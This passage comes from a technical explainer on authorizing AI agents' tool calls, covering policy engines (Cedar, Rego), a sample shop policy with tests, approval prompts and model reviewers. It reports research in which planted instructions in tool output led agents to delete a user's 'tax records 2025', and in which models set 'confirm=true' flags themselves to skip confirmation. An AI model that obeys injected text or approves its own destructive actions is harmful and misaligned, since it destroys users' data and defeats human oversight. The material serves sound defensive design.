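Under this design, `delete_customer` would stay closed until the request reached the step that opens it. Kang and colleagues tested a weaker version. The software removes the first unauthorized write after each user message and sends the agent a correction, but the gate then stays open until the next user message. If the agent ignores the correction and immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. The agent also continues if the verifier crashes. Kang and colleagues describe this mode as advisory and mention a gate that stays shut as a possible extension, which would be the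 better choice for a shop whose agent can delete customer records.

PolicyGuide was tested on tau-squared-bench, with GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier. The share of tasks that succeeded in all four runs rose from 46.0% to 62.0% for airline tasks and from 19.3% to 61.4% for telecom tasks, where the policy is full of long troubleshooting procedures. For retail tasks, it rose from 59.6% to 61.4%, which is not a statistically significant gain.

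Putting the same flowchart in the agent's prompt, without the verifier, worked much worse. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the share that succeeded every time was 25.0% with no flowchart, 32.5% with the flowchart in the prompt and 67.5% with the verifier. On 40 retail tasks, adding the flowchart to the prompt lowered that share from 57.5% to 35.0%.

Kang and colleagues tested attacks with CRAFT, in which simulated airline customers make false claims to get changes that the policy forbids. The attacks succeeded in 20.0% of runs without a guard, 12.5% with a guard that checks only writes, and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. With 20 tasks run four times each, that is about 16, 10 and 7 runs out of 80. The improvement over no guard looks real, but the three-run difference between the two guards is weak evidence that PolicyGuide works better.

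The verifier is itself a language model, and it can accept a step that never took place. When the researchers checked telecom runs against their own list of required steps, the guided agent reached the right outcome with every step in order in 56.2% of runs, compared with 17.5% for the unguided agent. In the other 43.8%, the guided agent still failed or skipped something.

### A record of the whole decision

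By the time the engine has checked the ticket, the request, the arguments and the earlier steps, the reasons for its verdict are scattered over several systems. He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, collect them in a single record called a Justification Proof. Despite the name, it's neither a mathematical proof nor an explanation from the agent. It has five fields:

```
JP = (M, S, Π, R, B)
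```

Filled in for the erasure request, they might contain this:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| M, the change | Delete customer 311 |
| S, the current state | Ticket 931 is open, asks for erasure and comes from customer 311; no unfinished orders; read at 14:02 |
| Π, the policy basis | Erasure rule, version 12 |
| R, the risk assessment | Irreversible, so a second approval is necessary |
| B, the limits of execution | This action on this customer only, before 14:07, after checking again that the ticket is open |

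To build the record, the system first converts the agent's request into a standard form, M, and collects the relevant state from the company's own services. It then evaluates the policy against that state to produce Π and R, and derives the limits from those two. Whoever approves the action may narrow the limits but can't widen them.

In He and Yu's example, an agent proposes shutting down a cloud server. The record contains the server's traffic, its owner, the systems that depend on it and any tags that protect it, rather than a claim from the agent such as "appears unused". The record permits the shutdown of that one server within five minutes, if a final check finds no traffic. Several independent evaluators then judge the same record. The agent contributes only the proposed action, and no later step requires a language model.

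He and Yu ran 10,000 simulated requests through a prototype, which blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones. A simpler policy check let 336 of them (14%) through because it relied on out-of-date state or lacked information about what depended on the target. The full decision took 58 milliseconds on average, a negligible delay when deleting a server.

This is the weakest evidence of the four, because the test involved no agent benchmark and no named model. He and Yu generated the requests themselves and injected the kinds of fault their design is meant to catch. The prototype blocked the 2,400 unsafe requests, but a system that refused everything would have done the same. They report that it processed all 2,000 emergency requests, but they don't report what share of all 7,600 legitimate requests it approved.

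The record is also only as accurate as the data that goes into it. Suppose customer 311 phones the shop to withdraw her request, and the person who takes the call forgets to close the ticket. The record will show the ticket as open, with a precise time and the correct version of the rule. Adding evaluators won't help if they all read the same ticket database.

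## How the engine evaluates the rules

When the agent asks to delete customer 311, several rules may apply at once, and they may disagree. The engine needs a fixed way to turn them into one verdict. That makes it a function:

```
D : Principal × Action × Resource × Context × Policy → { allow, ask, deny }
```

The principal is whoever is acting, here the user together with the agent. The action is the tool call, and the resource is the order or customer it affects. The context holds the other facts the harness has looked up, such as the ticket and the age of the order. The policy is the set of rules.

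Each rule has conditions and a verdict. If V(q) is the set of verdicts from all the rules whose conditions request q meets, then:

```
D(q) = deny                       if V(q) is empty
D(q) = the strictest one in V(q)  otherwise, where deny > ask > allow
```

Under the first line, the engine denies a call by default. Under the second, a prohibition overrides any number of permissions, and a rule requiring review overrides a rule that would allow the call without review.

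If prohibitions always override permissions, people can understand each prohibition on its own. If the shop writes "no agent may change a password", that rule holds whatever permissions somebody adds later. The drawback is that a permission can't create an exception, so if the shop later wants one agent to reset passwords, it has to edit the prohibition.

ai-tool-guard's *Policy Engine*, the documentation of a library for guarding tool calls, describes the same ranking of three verdicts. Its rules also have priority numbers, but these only set the order of evaluation, so a high-priority "allow" doesn't suppress a low-priority "deny". However, the library allows any call that no rule matches.

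"Ask" needs more care than the other two verdicts. Suppose the shop writes "ask about any refund over $100" without saying who may request one. If a warehouse worker's agent requests $200, no permission matches but the "ask" rule does, so the request goes to a reviewer, who may well assume that the worker was entitled to make it. To prevent this, an "ask" rule should include the same conditions on role and tenant as a permission.

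### Cedar and Rego

Two common open-source languages for writing such rules are Cedar, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, and Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent. They differ on nearly every point above.

| Situation | Cedar | Rego |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Allow or Deny | Any value the author chooses |
| No rule matches | Deny | Undefined, unless the author sets a default |
| A permission and a prohibition both match | Deny | Depends on how the author combines them |
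| A rule reads a missing field | Cedar skips the rule and reports an error alongside the decision | The rule usually just doesn't match |
| Order of the rules | Never matters | Matters only in a chain of `else` branches |

Cedar has the combining method built in. According to Cedar's documentation, the authorizer evaluates every policy and returns Deny if any `forbid` policy matches, Allow if at least one `permit` policy and no `forbid` policy matches, and Deny otherwise. AWS has used automated reasoning to prove that the authorizer denies by default, that `forbid` policies override `permit` policies, and that the order of the policies doesn't affect the result. A product built around Cedar can still behave differently. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service in which the outcome depends on a configured evaluation priority, so a buyer should check that setting.

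In Rego, the policy author has to write the combining method. A rule whose conditions fail has no value, which is different from being false. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* shows the usual remedy, the line `default allow := false`, which guarantees an answer even when the input lacks a field. If two rules give the same variable different values, evaluation stops with an error.

The program that calls Rego then determines what happens when the answer is undefined. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* documents a connection between Open Policy Agent and Vercel's toolkit for building agents. If the policy server is down, the toolkit denies the call. If no rule matches, the toolkit runs the call unless the policy includes a default denial.

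Cedar has no "ask" verdict, but the harness can derive one by evaluating a request twice. It first sends the request with `approved` set to false in the context. If Cedar denies the request, the harness tries again with `approved` set to true. An Allow on the second attempt means only the approval is missing, so the call should go to a reviewer.

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, puts Cedar in a gateway between agents and their tools. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives a rule for a refund tool, shortened here:

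```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "John" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

The rule combines a username from the login token with an amount from the model's tool call. Like Uppala's proxy, the gateway also hides tools from the agent. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the gateway works out in advance which tools the policies would always deny.

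### The order-support policy

The shop's policy is easier to write in Rego because it needs all three verdicts. It begins with a data file that lists the tools in the agent's role and the class of each:

```
{
  "agents": {
    "order-support": {
      "read_order":      "read",
      "read_ticket":     "read",
      "update_address":  "write",
      "update_account":  "write",
      "issue_refund":    "payment",
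      "delete_customer": "destructive",
      "grant_role":      "authority",
      "edit_policy":     "authority",
      "create_api_key":  "authority"
    }
  }
}
```

`update_account` is a new tool that changes one field of a customer's account, such as the phone number. A refund counts as destructive, but `issue_refund` has its own class because the rule for deletions requires an erasure ticket, which would make no sense when refunding a broken parcel.

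The policy itself is:

```
package shop.order_support

import rego.v1

default verdict := "deny"

verdict := "deny" if {
    count(prohibited) > 0
} else := "ask" if {
    count(reviewable) > 0
} else := "allow" if {
    count(permitted) > 0
}

# Conditions that several rules share
action_class := data.agents[input.agent][input.tool]

same_tenant if input.user.tenant == input.target.tenant

open_ticket if {
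    input.ticket.status == "open"
    input.ticket.customer == input.target.customer
}

support_case if {
    same_tenant
    "support_staff" in input.user.roles
    open_ticket
}

# Reads
permitted contains "read" if {
    action_class == "read"
    same_tenant
}

# Writes
permitted contains "write" if {
    action_class == "write"
    support_case
}

# Refunds
permitted contains "refund" if {
    action_class == "payment"
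    support_case
    input.order.age_days >= 0
    input.order.age_days < 30
    input.args.amount > 0
    input.args.amount < 500
    input.args.amount <= input.order.paid - input.order.refunded
}

# Deletions
reviewable contains "erasure" if {
    action_class == "destructive"
    same_tenant
    "administrator" in input.user.roles
    open_ticket
    input.ticket.type == "erasure"
    input.ticket.opened_by == input.target.customer
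}

# Roles, policy and credentials
prohibited contains "authority" if action_class == "authority"

safe_field if input.args.field in {"phone", "delivery_note"}

prohibited contains "account field" if {
    input.tool == "update_account"
    not safe_field
}
```

In plain English:

- Anyone at a business may have the agent read that business's records.
- Support staff may have it change a customer's record while that customer has an open ticket.
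- Support staff may also have it issue a refund on such a ticket if the order is less than 30 days old, the amount is under $500 and the customer hasn't already had the money back.
- An administrator may request a deletion if the customer has opened an erasure ticket, and a reviewer then decides.
- Nobody may use this agent to change roles, policies or credentials. On a customer's account, it may change only the phone number and the delivery note.

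A rule matches when all the conditions inside its braces hold. Each matching rule adds its name to one of three sets, `prohibited`, `reviewable` or `permitted`. The `else` chain at the top then checks the sets from strictest to most lenient, which implements the function D.

As before, the harness uses the login and the shop's database to fill in everything except the tool name and its arguments. The conditions on the ticket are the checks against the ticket database described earlier.

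The refund rule needs its lower limits because Rego can compare values of different types and sorts null, the usual database marker for an unknown value, before every number. Without a lower limit, an order with an unknown age would pass `age_days < 30`.

Suppose order 4417 belongs to customer 205, who opened ticket 902. Here are six requests and the engine's answers:

| Request | Rules that match | Verdict |
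|---|---|---|
| Maria's agent reads order 4417 | "read" permission | Allow |
| Maria's agent reads an order at another business | None | Deny |
| Maria's agent refunds $38 on order 4417, citing ticket 902 | "refund" permission | Allow |
| Priya's agent deletes customer 311, citing erasure ticket 931 | "erasure" review rule | Ask |
| Maria's agent sets customer 205's password, citing ticket 902 | "write" permission and "account field" prohibition | Deny |
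| Maria's agent changes the address on order 4417, but the ticket record has no status | None | Deny |

The password request meets every condition for a write. Maria works in support, the customer belongs to her business and the ticket is open. A customer who can talk the agent into setting a password could take over an account, so the prohibition has to override the permission to write.

The engine should log the two kinds of denial differently, naming the prohibition that matched for the password and reporting only that no rule applied for the incomplete ticket. Cedar makes the same distinction by returning a list of the policies that determined the decision. The list is empty when a request is denied by default. Without that information, a developer might try to fix the address change by loosening the rule for writes, when the fault is in the ticket database.

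### Rules from several sources

The shop wrote all of its rules in one file. In practice, the toolkit's developers, the company and the user may each contribute some. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime for agents on a user's own computer that evaluates such rules in layers. Its answers are allow, prompt and deny, and the decision procedure runs like this:

1. If a built-in safety check finds the call unsafe, deny it.
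2. If the session is in read-only mode and the tool isn't marked read-only, deny it.
3. If a restriction for this particular run matches, deny it.
4. Go through the host application's rules in order, and return the verdict of the first one that matches.
5. Do the same with the rules of the current mode, such as "workspace-write".
6. If nothing has matched, prompt the user if the tool requires confirmation, and otherwise allow the call.

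The first three steps can only deny a call, so a company can write a permissive rule at step 4 without cancelling a restriction that someone set for the current run. Before a tool runs, plugins can also deny the call or turn an "allow" into a prompt.

Step 4 is less safe because a matching "allow" ends the procedure. If the host's list contains "allow all shell commands" followed by "deny commands that delete files", the engine never reaches the deny rule. It also never reaches step 5, so the broad rule could override a mode's ban on destructive commands unless the built-in check catches them. The advantage of stopping at the first match is that a company can put "allow this one command" above "prompt for the rest", whereas under a strictest-verdict method it would have to rewrite the broader rule.

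Under step 6, a registered tool runs if no rule mentions it and nobody marked it as requiring confirmation. This fits poorly with the paper's description of the procedure as conservative.

One of the paper's case studies has a more serious problem. An agent drafts replies to support tickets, and the host's policy lets it send a reply if the `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. Jin and colleagues present this as separating the model's judgement from the host's authorization. But the model writes that argument, so it can authorize the reply by writing 0.95. The model also writes the amount of a refund, but the refund tool will send exactly the amount the engine checked, whereas the engine has no way to check whether a confidence score is accurate. The paper reports no measurements of how well any of these rules work.

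### Searching the rules with a solver

A person can check the shop's file by reading it, but reading isn't enough when there are several hundred rules or when a language model drafted them. In those cases it can help to use a solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist.

AWS's Cedar Analysis tool turns policies into formulas and checks them for several kinds of mistake. In one of AWS's examples, a permission can never apply because it requires a customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum", when the author meant "or". In another, one rule allows gold customers refunds under $100 and a second forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers, so the prohibition cancels the whole permission.

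The tool can also compare two versions of a policy. Suppose a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items unless the order contains limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception to "unless it contains limited-edition products and more than 200 items". The extra condition narrows the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the change looks stricter. Cedar Analysis reports that the new version is more permissive.

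AgentCore can run such checks whenever someone adds a rule. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, the strict setting tests the new rule together with all existing rules and rejects it if the analysis finds a problem. A looser setting checks only that the rule fits the list of known tools and their parameters.

The analysis can't determine whether a valid rule is the intended one. AWS's refund example is supposed to permit "$500 or less", but the condition is `amount < 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The analysis doesn't catch this error because the rule isn't contradictory and doesn't permit or deny everything, so somebody has to test the boundary.

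Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a solver on policies that a language model writes. The model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of normal tasks and records of attacks. The rules fall into three layers:

- Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources the user's request requires.
- Hard invariants apply to every task. For example, the agent may not delete anything unless the task calls for deletion.
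- Procedural obligations deal with uncertain cases, such as a recipient the model made up, by requiring approval or some other step first.

The system first reduces each call to a fixed set of labels, each with a limited number of values, and the rules test these labels instead of the raw text. Ordinary code supplies most labels, such as whether the tool deletes something. A language model supplies a few, such as whether a recipient came from the user or from injected content.

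Because the labels have a limited number of values, the solver can cover every combination. Administrators or developers state a safety requirement A, and the solver, a program called Z3, looks for a counterexample:

```
∃ r, v :  Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v)
```

This checks whether any valid combination of labels r gets a verdict v that breaks the requirement A. At the shop, A might be "the agent never deletes a customer without an erasure ticket". If the deletion rule omitted the ticket type, Z3 would return a counterexample with an administrator and an open complaint. The model would then revise the rules, and Z3 would search again. Deployment has to wait until Z3 finds no counterexample to any requirement.

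Zhang and colleagues tested the finished policies on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must legitimately follow some instructions that they find along the way. Each cell gives the result without and with ActGov:

| Agent's model | AgentDyn, attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn, ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo, attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
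| Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6%, 0.4% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 6.9%, 0.0% | 85.7%, 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.6%, 0.4% | 65.0%, 61.7% | 3.1%, 0.0% | 85.7%, 73.5% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6%, 0.7% | 76.7%, 60.0% | 6.1%, 0.0% | 87.8%, 75.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.1%, 0.7% | 46.7%, 43.3% | 3.6%, 0.0% | 65.3%, 61.2% |

That leaves one or two successful attacks per model out of AgentDyn's 280, down from between 10 and 31. The task completion rate falls by between zero and about 17 percentage points. Progent, an earlier system that restricts tools by rules, did better in one combination of model and benchmark, DeepSeek on AgentDojo, where it completed 81.6% of ordinary tasks and let 0.8% of attacks through. With the same model on AgentDyn, it completed only 21.7% of tasks.

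These results deserve somewhat less weight because GPT-5.5 wrote the policies over ten rounds and people reviewed them. In a fully automatic version with five rounds and half the training data, the DeepSeek agent completed 53.3% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks with the best policy writer and about 30% with each of the other two. The data was also split into training and test sets by pairs of tasks and attacks, so the same task could appear in both sets with a different attack.

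The policies worked badly outside the benchmark they were written for. The DeepSeek agent completed 10.0% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks with rules written for AgentDojo, and 22.4% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with rules written for AgentDyn. No attacks succeeded in either case, but an agent that can complete so few tasks is also hard to misuse. An organization that adopted this method would have to generate rules from its own tickets, and probably regenerate them whenever it added tools.

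Zhang and colleagues don't say how many gaps or conflicts Z3 found, and they didn't test policies written without it, so it's also unclear how much the solver contributed. The proof covers only the stated requirements and assumes the labels are correct. If the language model labels an attacker's account number as the user's choice, the engine will apply the verified policy using that false label.

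### Three common mistakes and their tests

A test gives the policy a made-up request and checks the verdict. Open Policy Agent includes a test runner, which its *Policy Testing* documentation recommends for checking rules as requirements change. The tests don't need a model or a running agent, so the shop can run them after every edit.

The tests below share two requests that differ only in the tool and its arguments:

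```
facts := {
    "agent":  "order-support",
    "user":   {"id": "maria", "roles": ["support_staff"], "tenant": "bakery"},
    "target": {"customer": "205", "tenant": "bakery"},
    "ticket": {"id": "902", "customer": "205", "status": "open"}
}

password_change := object.union(facts, {
    "tool": "update_account", "args": {"field": "password"}
})

address_change := object.union(facts, {
    "tool": "update_address", "args": {"address": "12 Mill Lane"}
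})
```

**A permission that shadows a prohibition.** Agentao's host rules can have this fault, and so can the shop's policy if someone reorders the chain at the top:

```
verdict := "allow" if {
    count(permitted) > 0
} else := "deny" if {
    count(prohibited) > 0
}
```

Reads, address changes and refunds all still work, so nobody would notice in daily use. The test needs a request that both kinds of rule match:

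```
test_prohibition_wins if {
    count(permitted) > 0 with input as password_change
    count(prohibited) > 0 with input as password_change
    verdict == "deny" with input as password_change
}
```

The first two lines confirm that the rules overlap. Without them, if a later edit stopped the permission from matching, the test would still pass but would no longer check the order of the chain.

**A missing field that counts as true.** Suppose someone rewrites the ticket condition as "not closed":

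```
closed_ticket if input.ticket.status == "closed"

open_ticket if {
    not closed_ticket
    input.ticket.customer == input.target.customer
}
```

If the status is missing, `closed_ticket` is undefined, and Rego treats `not closed_ticket` as true. The address change then goes through on a ticket that may have been closed for a year. To catch this, the test removes the field from a request that would otherwise pass:

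```
test_ticket_without_status if {
    incomplete := json.remove(address_change, ["ticket/status"])
    verdict == "allow" with input as address_change
    verdict == "deny" with input as incomplete
}
```

The shop's policy also uses `not` in its prohibition on account fields, but the effect there is safe. If the model leaves out the field name, `safe_field` is undefined, so the prohibition applies.

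In Cedar, the danger lies in prohibitions. Consider this one:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"update_account", resource)
when { context.field == "password" };
```

If the request has no `field`, the condition produces an error and Cedar skips the prohibition. A matching permission then lets the call through. The designers considered denying every request that caused an error, but worried that one faulty policy added to a hundred good ones could stop a whole application. In version 4.11.0, skipping is still the only mode in Cedar's code. The rule is safer if it lists what is acceptable and checks that the field exists:

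```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"update_account", resource)
unless {
  context has field &&
  ["phone", "delivery_note"].contains(context.field)
};
```

The harness can also refuse any call for which Cedar returns an error. That seems sensible for writes and deletions, where a short outage does less harm than a skipped prohibition. For reads, the shop might prefer to follow Cedar's decision despite the error.

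Missing information can also let a call through before any rule runs. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes a setting with three options for when the code that identifies the user fails: raise the error (the default), deny the call, or proceed. AI SDK has a helper for developers' own machines that approves every call if no policy is configured. If a live system used this helper and lost the setting that locates the policy file, the agent would run without any rules. A test of the deployed system should therefore send one call that the policy forbids and confirm that it fails.

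**A wildcard that matches too much.** Listing every tool is tedious, so someone might add a shortcut:

```
action_class := "write" if startswith(input.tool, "update_")
```

This works until the shop connects a server with a tool called `update_login`. Support staff can then change logins through the agent, although nobody decided that they should. A test can try every tool the servers currently offer and compare the ones that are open with a list that a person has approved:

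```
test_tools_open_to_support if {
    open := {tool |
        some tool in data.server_tools
        request := object.union(address_change, {"tool": tool})
        verdict == "allow" with input as request
    }
    open == {"read_order", "read_ticket", "update_address"}
}
```

The harness saves the servers' tool names in `data.server_tools` before the test. When `update_login` appears there, the test fails and someone has to review it. `update_account` is not on the approved list because this request doesn't name a safe field.

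According to *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'*, by the security vendor SecureW2, Unit 42 researchers found that AgentCore's starter kit created cloud permissions with wildcards that let any agent read and alter every other agent's memory. Those permissions were part of AWS's general access system, not Cedar, so even a perfect Cedar file wouldn't have prevented the problem.

A pattern can also match nothing. *Agent Policy Engine Design*, a programming tutorial, includes a rule meant to forbid every action matching `delete_*`. The code checks whether the action's name is equal to the pattern, so `delete_document` never matches. The tutorial's test still reports that the engine blocked a deletion, because no permission covered it and the default is to deny. If someone added a permission for all actions on documents, the engine would allow the deletion. A better test would add that permission first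 and then check that the deletion is still blocked.

After these tests, the shop can try the policy on real requests without enforcing it. According to AI SDK, the first version of a policy almost always denies things its author didn't mean to. Its trial mode logs each verdict but approves every call, so the policy provides no protection during the trial. AgentCore can test a single rule while still enforcing the others. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* explains that AgentCore counts how many decisions the new rule would have changed. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the rule won't interrupt current work. But a zero isn't evidence that the rule would stop a password change, because a week of ordinary tickets may not include any attempt to make one.

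## Human and model reviewers for undecided actions

Priya's request to delete customer 311 gets the verdict "ask", so a person or another language model has to review it. The shop has to decide who reviews such requests, what the reviewer sees and what happens if nobody answers.

Coding agents usually ask the user running the session to decide. Asking Priya would catch a mistake by the agent, such as the wrong customer number, but not her own mistake or an action by someone who had stolen her login. The shop should therefore ask a second administrator to review deletions.

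### What the reviewer sees

Most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs. Some ask whether to allow "this action" without describing it.

A reviewer can see the complete command and still not know what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Prompts that showed commands instead of their effects were a factor in 31 of the 290 reports the study examined.

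*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends that prompts show whether the user can undo the action. For Priya's request, a prompt with that information might look like this:

```
Delete customer 311?

Requested by   Priya, through the order-support agent
Effect         erases the account and 14 past orders
Undo           impossible, no backup exists
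Evidence       erasure ticket 931, opened by customer 311, still open

[Approve]   [Reject]
```

The harness fills in these lines from the login, the database and the shop's record of action classes.

### When nobody answers

If Priya's colleague has gone home, the prompt goes unanswered. Existing products differ in what they do when no one is there to answer. Claude Code's `dontAsk` mode, meant for unattended scripts, denies nearly every call that would otherwise prompt someone, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Yao and colleagues found in the source code of Crush, another coding agent, that it approves calls automatically when it runs without a user.

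A deletion must not go ahead if no reviewer responds. But refusing a proper request outright wastes the work, because Priya would have to start again the next morning.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenPort Protocol*, specify a gateway that avoids this by saving the held write as a draft. For the erasure request, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the tool name and arguments. The gateway checks the agent's identity, its permissions and how many requests it has sent recently. If any check fails, the gateway refuses the request and saves nothing.
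2. If the request passes but may not run immediately, the gateway saves a draft and gives the agent its number. The draft records the call, who made it, its risk level, any justification, and the permissions and settings in force at the time.
3. An administrator reviews the waiting drafts in a separate interface, where the agent's credentials don't work.
4. If the administrator approves the draft, the gateway runs the action and links the result to that draft. If the administrator rejects it, the gateway cancels it.
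5. The agent checks the draft's status from time to time, and can meanwhile tell the customer that her request is waiting for approval.

Requests that the user had no authority to make, such as a deletion for Maria, are refused in step 1 and do not enter the queue.

Drafts also let an administrator review a day's deletions in one sitting instead of answering each one in the middle of other work. However, a draft in this scheme can only be waiting, confirmed, canceled or failed. It never expires, so a request could sit in the queue for a month and then go through. The shop should add a deadline after which waiting drafts lapse.

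An administrator can also turn off drafts for chosen tools for a limited period. High-risk actions then need a justification, but the gateway accepts any non-empty text.

Zhu and colleagues evaluate reference software and not reviewers, so whether people judge drafts better than they judge prompts remains untested.

### Whether anyone is asked at all

When an agent uses MCP tools, the application that runs it can show the user a prompt before sending a call. The server that provides the tool can also ask the user a question, which the protocol calls elicitation, but only if the application passes the question on. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it doesn't require either the application or the server to ask.

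In a November 2026 study, Yao and colleagues sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry and estimated that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). They also read the code of 41 popular open-source programs that connect models to such tools. By default, 32 of these programs have no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 developer toolkits.

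Many server developers and application developers rely on each other to ask for confirmation. One server for map software skips its own confirmation by default because its developers expect applications to ask. Another server, for databases, asks before it drops a database, but goes ahead if the application can't relay the question. Several popular applications neither relay the question nor prompt on their own, so with them the server drops the database without asking anyone.

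Yao and colleagues paired each destructive tool in their sample with each of the 25 applications. In 60.7% of the pairs, the call would run without anyone's approval. Each application counts equally regardless of how many people use it, and users may have changed the default settings. Adding seven closed-source applications, such as Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure to 47.5%.

They also calculated what would happen if the defaults changed:

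| Default for the 25 applications | Destructive calls that run unapproved | Destructive calls refused | Harmless tools that trigger a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As found | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every application prompts unless the tool's hints mark it as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Destructive tools refuse unless a person has answered the server | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

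All percentages are shares of tool and application pairs. The last column covers tools that the researchers' program flagged as destructive but that turned out not to be.

Relaying servers' questions barely helps because so few servers send any. Prompting for every tool that lacks safe hints would help a great deal. The remaining 5.4% comes from destructive tools whose hints describe them as harmless, and this figure covers only tools that the researchers' program flagged. Including the tools it missed, the figure across all 41 programs is at least 10.6%.

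But 82.6% of the harmless tools would then trigger a question, up from 32.5%. Yao and colleagues counted whether a prompt appears, not whether anyone reads it, so the 5.4% is a benefit only to the extent that people keep paying attention when they see many more prompts.

### A flag that the model sets is not an approval

Some servers try to get the user's confirmation by adding an argument to the tool. For example, the first call to `delete_note` fails with a message that it needs `confirm=true`, and the developer expects the agent to check with the user before trying again. But the model writes the arguments, so it can set `confirm=true` without asking anyone.

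Yao and colleagues tested this with a small server that stored notes. The user asked the agent to delete a note called "old draft". When the agent listed the notes, the list contained a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. They ran five low-cost models through four developer toolkits, with three versions of the test:

| Version of the test | Planted deletions attempted | Planted deletions carried out |
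|---|---|---|
| No confirmation flag | 180 | 180 |
| Flag needed, planted text doesn't mention it | 169 | 127 |
| Flag needed, planted text includes it | 175 | 172 |

The flag stopped a quarter of the attempts when the attacker hadn't mentioned it, but almost none when the attacker had. Four of the models made all of these attempts. The fifth, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never tried to delete the tax records, but it too treated the flag as a formality, since in 135 of 160 runs it sent `confirm=true` in its first call to delete the old draft, before the server requested it.

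A flag like this is also a common fallback. Yao and colleagues found 168 tools that ask the user through the application by default. When the application can't relay the question, 100 of them accept a flag from the model instead, 30 go ahead without confirmation, and 38 refuse.

In the shop's system, the harness should therefore record that an administrator clicked "Approve", and the engine should ignore any argument in which the agent claims to have that approval.

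### How well people judge the prompts

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presents a whole plan, they reject it 39% of the time.

Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Finding out what human reviewers miss requires showing them dangerous commands.

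Anthropic compared human reviewers with Claude Code's automatic classifier. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 cases (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

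Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking faster from the start.

The 13.6% figure is probably too low for people doing their own work. The testers weren't in their own codebases, so they had nothing to lose and knew less about what a command would destroy. A developer whose own production database is at stake would likely check more carefully. Anthropic also chose the commands and sells the classifier that did better. Still, the testers' rate would have to rise more than sixfold to match the classifier's 89%.

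Surveyed developers report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands and reading secrets. Of these developers, 64% said they often approve at least one type without close review. The share was only slightly lower among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code (61%) than among the rest (67%).

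Developers who knew of problems with agents reported less careful review. Among those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more, but the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The data are self-reported, and the sample wasn't meant to represent all developers.

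Developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line lists of what changed, were less likely to carelessly approve destructive commands, production changes, or access to secrets or personal data. The survey can't show that inspecting diffs caused this, but the result fits the idea that people judge better when they have something concrete to check.

Tired users also turn off approval prompts. According to Anthropic, about 62% of Claude Code users have used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. OpenAI's *running codex safely* explains that Codex users can similarly approve a type of action for the rest of the session. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI allowed every command starting with `python`, which covers almost anything a program can do. One person had given standing permission to start another copy of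 Codex with all approvals off.

An agent's software shouldn't infer from such clicks that the user is happy with the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. If Maria has approved forty address changes in a row, her approvals are weak evidence that she would approve the next one after reading it.

### How well models judge them

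In May 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* described screening by risk, which is meant to combine few prompts with high security, as an academic idea that products had not adopted. That changed in August, when a model reviewer became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's paid plans. It later became the default for interactive terminal sessions generally.

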